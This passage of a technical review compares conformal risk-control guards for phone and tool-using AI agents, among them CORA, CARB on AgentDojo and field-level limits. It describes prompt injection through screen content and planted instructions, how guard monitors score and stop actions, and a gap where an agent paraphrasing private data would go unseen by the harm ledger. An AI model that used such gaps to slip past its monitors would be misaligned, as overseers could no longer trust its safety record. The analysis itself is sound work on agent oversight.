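*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) applies a related method to robots that work near people. A model gives a probability to each thing the person might intend, such as which of five hallways they will drive through, and a planner works out the best robot action for each intent. If several likely intents call for the same action, the robot adds up their probabilities and doesn't need to ask which one is right. It asks only when the likely intents call for different actions.

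Their system, RCIP, tests many combinations of settings and keeps those whose risk is very probably within the limit, as Quach and colleagues' sampling method does, rather than using conformal risk control. The settings are the confidence cut-off and the temperature, a number that makes the model's probabilities more or less extreme. This approach doesn't require the loss to fall as caution increases, so RCIP can limit both missed actions and the help rate, even though more caution means fewer missed actions but more requests for help. If no combination meets both limits, RCIP returns none.

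In tasks with several steps, the calibration data cover a run only up to the first missed action, as in KnowNo, so the guarantee raises every other limit by the limit on missed actions. With limits of 15% for missed actions and 30% for questions, the robot could ask in up to 45% of tasks.

Lidard and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios with δ = 0.01 and compared RCIP with KnowNo:

| Task | Target | RCIP plan success | RCIP help rate | KnowNo plan success | KnowNo help rate | Success without help |
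|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing hallways, simulated | 85% | 86% | 27% | 87% | 58% | 59% |
| Moving around a person at home, simulated | 85% | 86% | 0% | 88% | 58% | 61% |
| Sorting objects into three bins | 75% | 76% | 87% | 75% | 98% | 58% |
| Sorting with two arms | 75% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 93% | 40% |

RCIP asked less often in every task, and the hallway result is the most convincing. With a better prediction model, the hallway robot's help rate fell from 27% to 4% at about the same success rate. The second row of the table is hard to believe as printed, because it reports 86% success for a robot that never asks, which should do no better than the 61% it achieves without help. On the real robots, people still had to answer requests for help in most tasks.

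Risk in these experiments means the rate of missed actions or of questions, not physical harm, so a collision in the hallway counts no more than a delay. The method accepts any loss between 0 and 1, so a developer could give collisions more weight, but would need more data than with conformal risk control. To show with 99% confidence that a catastrophe happens in at most one task in 1,000, a single setting must go through 4,603 calibration tasks without one. Conformal risk control, whose guarantee also averages over calibration sets, would need 999. Lidard and colleagues' guarantee, like KnowNo's, does not cover faulty movements, which they hope to include in later calibration.

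## Should the harm limit apply to each action or to the whole task?

Conformal risk control limits the average loss per case, and the developer decides whether a case is a single action or a whole task. A software agent may tap, type and call other programs dozens of times to finish one task, so a 1% limit on each action can allow much more harm per task than a 1% limit on the whole task.

### A limit on each action

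*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit to each action. Its system guards an agent that operates a phone. The agent looks at the screen and proposes a tap, a swipe or some text to type. Before the phone carries this out, a second model, the Guardian, gives the action a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the user's goal, the screen and the recent history. If the score is at or below a threshold τ, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a third model, the Diagnostician, recommends asking the user to confirm, having the agent reconsider, or aborting. To protect against pop-ups and messages that try to redirect the agent, the Guardian and the Diagnostician keep the user's original goal fixed and treat any text on the screen as evidence, never as an instruction.

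The loss for an action is 1 if it is harmful and its score is at most τ, and 0 otherwise. Raising τ lets more actions through, so it never lowers the loss, and calibration picks the highest τ that the usual conformal risk control rule allows. With 1,075 labelled actions and a risk budget of 5%, up to 52 harmful actions may pass. Feng and colleagues keep all actions from one task in the same data split. However, the rule still counts each action as a separate case, although actions from the same task are not independent.

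### A percentage of what?

According to Feng and colleagues, a user who sets α to 0.01 can be sure that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". The actual guarantee is weaker, because an action that the system holds back has a loss of zero but still counts as a case. The limit therefore applies to harmful executions as a share of all proposed actions. The limit for executed actions alone is α divided by the share executed, as with the coverage guarantee for a robot that acts alone. If the phone executes half of the proposed actions, α = 0.01 allows up to 2% of the executed ones to be harmful. If it executes a tenth, the limit is 10%.

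Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish two measures of risk. Marginal deployment risk is the expected loss per case, counting cases the system declines as zero. It suits a user who has a fixed limit on total harm and doesn't mind if the system accepts a few risky cases. Selective deployment risk is the average loss per accepted case, which suits a user who wants every accepted case to be low-risk.

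Ordinary conformal risk control handles only the first. As *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out, it avoids dividing by the number of accepted cases, which is itself random. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) and Bai and Jin both offer methods for the second. Bai and Jin compute a number E for each new case, built so that the average of loss × E is at most 1. If the system accepts only cases with E of at least 1/α, then αE is at least 1 whenever it accepts, so

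average of (loss if accepted) ≤ α × average of (loss × E) ≤ α

This gives the marginal limit. The selective limit comes from feeding the E values of a whole batch of cases into a multiple-testing procedure. A phone agent proposes its actions one at a time, and each depends on the one before, so the batch method would fit a queue of unrelated requests better than the steps of one episode.

### CORA on harmful and harmless tasks

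To test their system, Feng and colleagues wrote Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 benign phone tasks. The harmful ones cover 29 apps and fall into three equal groups. In the first, the user asks for something harmful. In the second, content on the screen is meant to redirect the agent. In the third, the request is harmless but the agent makes a damaging mistake, such as choosing the wrong recipient. Each step has a label for whether it would do harm.

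The table gives results for the harmful tasks. AutoGLM is an open phone agent, and CORA wraps its protections around it. The last column divides the first by the second:

| System | Harmful executions, share of all steps | Steps executed | Harmful share of executed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40% | 37.5% | 1.1% |
| AutoGLM | 3.58% | 44.4% | 8.1% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 79.8% | 5.5% |

CORA did more harm than AutoGLM per proposed step but less per executed step, so the choice of denominator reverses the order of the last two rows. Feng and colleagues also publish the last column directly, but for some systems their figure is lower than the share of all steps. That is impossible by their own definitions, because the executed steps are a subset of all steps.

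The CORA paper calls the middle column the "goal achievement rate", but its formula only measures how many steps the phone executed, so CORA's 79.8% doesn't show that it finished more tasks. A better sign of its usefulness is that it intervened in only 0.42% of steps on the benign tasks, compared with 19% on the harmful ones. In a separate test on 20 harmless tasks, AutoGLM completed 6 alone and 8 with CORA, a difference that could easily be chance.

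When Feng and colleagues combine the two halves of the benchmark, CORA's harm rate falls from 4.37% to 2.19% of steps. The benign tasks contain no harmful steps, so adding them halves the rate without changing anything the agent does. On the combined benchmark, 2.4% of CORA's executed steps are harmful, compared with 2.5% for AutoGLM.

None of this tests the guarantee, because the researchers deliberately kept Phone-Harm separate from the calibration data. They checked the 5% budget on 1,075 held-out actions instead. With the calibrated threshold, the phone executed 90% of these actions, and harmful executions made up 2.4% of all 1,075, which is within the budget.

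However, in another comparison with the same threshold, which tested the Diagnostician, the phone executed 93.3% of actions and harmful executions rose to 5.67%. If both results describe the same 1,075 actions, the phone executed 36 more of them in this comparison, and 35 of those were harmful. The Diagnostician probably released actions that the Guardian had rejected. The calibrated loss counts only actions that score below the threshold, so it leaves this harm out. A maker could include it by counting every harmful action the phone executes, whichever model approved it.

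### One action in a hundred

A user who gives an agent a task will probably care whether the task caused harm, and a per-action harm rate can hide this. If an agent takes 100 actions and one of them sends a private file to a stranger, only 1% of its actions were harmful, but the task still caused harm.

How much the rate hides depends on how the harmful actions cluster. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 episodes of 100 actions each, and 1% of the actions, or 1,000, are harmful:

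| Harmful actions in each harmed episode | Episodes harmed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |

Every row meets a 1% limit per action. All the Phone-Harm measures count steps, so they don't reveal which row CORA is closest to.

Yu and colleagues state the problem formally in the first part of their Proposition 1. For any budget α and any higher rate p, there are tasks on which the harmful share of executed actions never exceeds α in any episode, wherever the agent stops, yet an agent that executes everything does harm in a share p of episodes. Their proof uses episodes with at least 1/α actions, the last of which is harmful with probability p. For example, if α = 1%, p = 40% and each episode has 100 actions, 40% of episodes end in harm. The harmful share is 1% in those episodes and zero in the others, so the average is only 0.4%.

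A strict enough limit per action also limits the harm per episode. The share of harmed episodes can't exceed the average number of harmful actions per episode, which is the rate per proposed action times the average number of proposals. To keep harm to 5% of episodes when they average 100 proposals, a developer would need a per-action limit of 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 calibration actions. If harmful actions tend to come in clusters, this limit will make the agent stop more often than necessary.

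### Counting harm over the episode

Yu and colleagues' method, CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget), calibrates directly on episodes. The maker first defines a ledger, a list of harmful events that a program can recognise in the record of what the agent did. In the main version, an episode's loss is 1 if any event on the list happened before the agent stopped, and 0 otherwise. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) defines loss in a similar way for chains of agents. It uses the worst loss in the chain for safety or privacy violations, and notes that adding up the losses is the natural choice for costs.

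As in CORA, a scorer rates each proposed action before it happens. But the first time a score exceeds the threshold, CARB ends the run and hands the task to a person or an isolated test environment. To calibrate, the maker lets the agent run without any guard, records the episodes, and replays each one to see where every possible threshold would have stopped it. Here are two invented episodes of three actions:

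- In episode A, the scores are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, and the third action does harm.
- In episode B, the scores are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.80, and the second action does harm.

| Threshold | Episode A | Loss | Episode B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Stops after two actions | 0 | Stops after one action | 0 |
| 0.50 | Stops after two actions | 0 | Stops after two actions | 1 |
| 0.90 | Runs to the end | 1 | Runs to the end | 1 |

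At a threshold of 0.50, CARB stops episode B too late, so the harm still counts. Raising the threshold can lengthen a run but never shorten it, so the loss never falls as the threshold rises. The usual calibration rule therefore limits the expected share of harmed episodes. This requires the episodes to be exchangeable, but not the actions within them, as in KnowNo's calibration on whole tasks.

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) also calibrates on whole runs, but it sets the loss to zero whenever the system intervenes. Under that rule, episode B would count as harmless at 0.50. This suits the paper's main application, an agent that looks up documents and writes an answer, because a bad document does no damage if nobody receives the answer. It would be the wrong loss for an agent that has already sent money by the time the system intervenes.

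Their system combines the risk scores of the steps into one score for the run:

run score = 1 − (1 − score of step 1) × (1 − score of step 2) × …

Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 combine to about 0.5, so several modest risks can together trigger an intervention. In one experiment, an agent searched for a passage to support its answer, and the search became harder after calibration. Calibrating only on the final answer let 32% of runs through with a failure at some step, against a target of 8%. Calibrating on whole runs let almost no such runs through, but it raised the share of runs with an intervention from 45% to 68%.

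A replayed episode matches what would have happened only if the guard does not affect the agent before stopping the run. CORA can ask the user a question or tell the agent to reconsider, and the agent then continues along a path that the recorded episode does not contain. To calibrate such a system on episodes, the maker would have to collect new runs that include these interventions. CARB avoids this problem by giving up on the rest of the task.

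### The AgentDojo test

Yu and colleagues tested CARB on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out an ordinary request while the data it reads may contain instructions planted by an attacker. They recorded 984 unguarded episodes for each of two open 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The ledger covered five kinds of harm: leaks of private data, financial actions, irreversible actions, messages to other people, and security events. The researchers calibrated on half of the episodes and tested on the other half, over 200 random splits.

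For comparison, they calibrated a per-action method, which divides the harm in an episode by the number of executed actions. The table gives the share of episodes with harm under each method. The last two columns belong to the per-episode method:

| Model and budget | No guard | Per-action limit | Per-episode limit | Episodes stopped | Tasks completed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 52% | 17% |
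| Qwen2.5, 10% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 7.7% | 33% | 26% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 22.5% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 99% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 54% | 11% |

In three of the four rows, the per-action method left as much harm as no guard, even though the harmful share of executed actions stayed within budget every time. For Qwen2.5, that share was 2.7%, but 13.3% of episodes did harm. The ratio suggests that harmed episodes had only about five executed actions each. In phone tasks with dozens of taps, the same share of harmful actions could mean that a much larger share of tasks do harm.

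The per-action method is Yu and colleagues' stand-in for this kind of control, not CORA, which pools the actions from all tasks and divides by the number of proposed actions. The stand-in scored each action without using the history, while the per-episode methods used some of it, so the test does not isolate the effect of changing the unit. The low per-action rate is still good evidence that the unit matters, because the agent was already within its limit and the method had little need to intervene.

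The per-episode limit held on average, but it sharply reduced task completion. Qwen2.5 completed 44% of its tasks without a guard and 17% with a 5% budget. With the same 5% budget, Qwen3 stopped in 99% of episodes and finished almost nothing. At 2.5%, Qwen2.5 also stopped in 98% of episodes. The scorer can't separate harmful episodes from harmless ones well enough. The amount of calibration data isn't the problem, since 492 episodes would in theory allow budgets down to about 0.2%.

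Completed tasks also include some in which the agent did harm. Yu and colleagues did not study what happens after the agent hands a task over to a person. Someone who takes over a half-finished booking may find that the agent has paid for the flight but not the hotel.

### Harm that no single step reveals

Some harms are hard to see in any one action. In Yu and colleagues' main example, an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note, and later emails the note to someone outside the organisation. Reading the certificate, writing notes and sending email may each be part of the job. The guard can detect the leak only by connecting the email to the certificate.

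Labels for single steps can miss leaks that build up over several steps. The people who labelled Phone-Harm saw the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action, but no later events, and the tasks were written so that one identifiable step causes the harm. That makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out gradual leaks.

The second part of Proposition 1 shows how many harmless emails a guard must block if it can't detect the connection. Suppose a share p of episodes end in a harmful email, the rest end in a harmless one, and the scores up to and including the email are the same in both kinds of episode. The guard then has to let both kinds of email through at the same rate, q. The share of harmed episodes is p × q, so staying within the harm limit α requires q ≤ α/p. With p = 20% and α = 5%, q is at most 25%, so the guard blocks at least 75% of the harmless emails.

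If the scorer gets the entire history, unrelated private files can make a harmless email look suspicious. Yu and colleagues' second method, G-CARB, therefore gives it only the relevant part. G-CARB links records that share an identifier or an exact piece of text, then selects those on a path from a private source to the proposed action. If there is no such path, it selects the records the action depends on. The ledger still covers everything the agent did.

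On AgentDojo, this roughly halved the number of records the scorer had to read at budgets of 5% and 10%. For Qwen2.5 at 5%, it also raised the share of completed tasks by ten percentage points compared with the full history. But a random selection of the same number of records did about as well, because the scorer adds fixed points for features such as an earlier private record, whether or not the record has anything to do with the proposed action. Dropping records at random removes some of those points and prevents some needless stops. The per-episode figures in the table above come from the random selection.

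The selection did matter in a set of artificial episodes, with 80 leaks and 240 harmless runs that resembled them. All the methods caught every leak, but G-CARB stopped none of the harmless runs, while using the full history stopped a third of them and random selection stopped two thirds. Yu and colleagues designed these episodes to make the links informative. The results therefore show that the idea can work, but AgentDojo provides no evidence that it helps on more natural tasks.

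*DreamGuard* (2026) gives each step two scores, one for the immediate hazard of the proposed action and one for the risk that has built up so far. It can hold an action because of the accumulated risk even if the action looks harmless on its own.

All of this depends on the harm leaving a trace software can recognise. When Yu and colleagues withheld the exact text and the records of where data came from from the scorer, the guard caught none of the artificial leaks. The ledger has a similar weakness because it detects leaks of private data by looking for an exact marker. An agent that paraphrases the data may leak it without adding to the loss, and calibration would then count a harmful episode as safe. The guarantee covers only the harm that the ledger records, and nobody has independently checked the AgentDojo ledger for such errors.

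### When one action is still too large a unit

A single action can hide harm just as a long episode can. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, consider an agent that fills in the fields of a command, such as the recipient and text of an email. Outside content may reasonably influence the text, but it should never determine the recipient. In their data, destination fields, which determine where something goes, made up about 12% of all fields. If the maker limits violations to 1% of all fields and every violation falls on a destination field, about 8% of destination fields can be wrong (0.01/0.12).

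In one test by Rahman and colleagues, a 10% limit on the average kept violations to 2.9% of all fields, yet every attacked recipient or account field got through. They therefore calibrate a separate threshold for each type of field, as a robot's maker might for each group of tasks. With a 1% limit on recipients and accounts, violations stayed at or below 0.3% for all six language models they tried. But their measure of the useful work that remained was only 9% to 15%, compared with up to 43% for methods with a single threshold, some of which broke the limit. The scores in this comparison also used the attacker's text, which a real guard would not have.

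Rare fields have too little calibration data for the method to certify a low limit. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, and the smallest limit the method could certify for them averaged between 7% and 64%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues pool such fields with other high-risk ones, which brings back some of the averaging they wanted to avoid.

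The whole episode still needs its own limit, even when each action or field has one. An agent that fills in 20 recipient fields during one task, each with a 1% chance of a violation, could do harm in up to 20% of its episodes.
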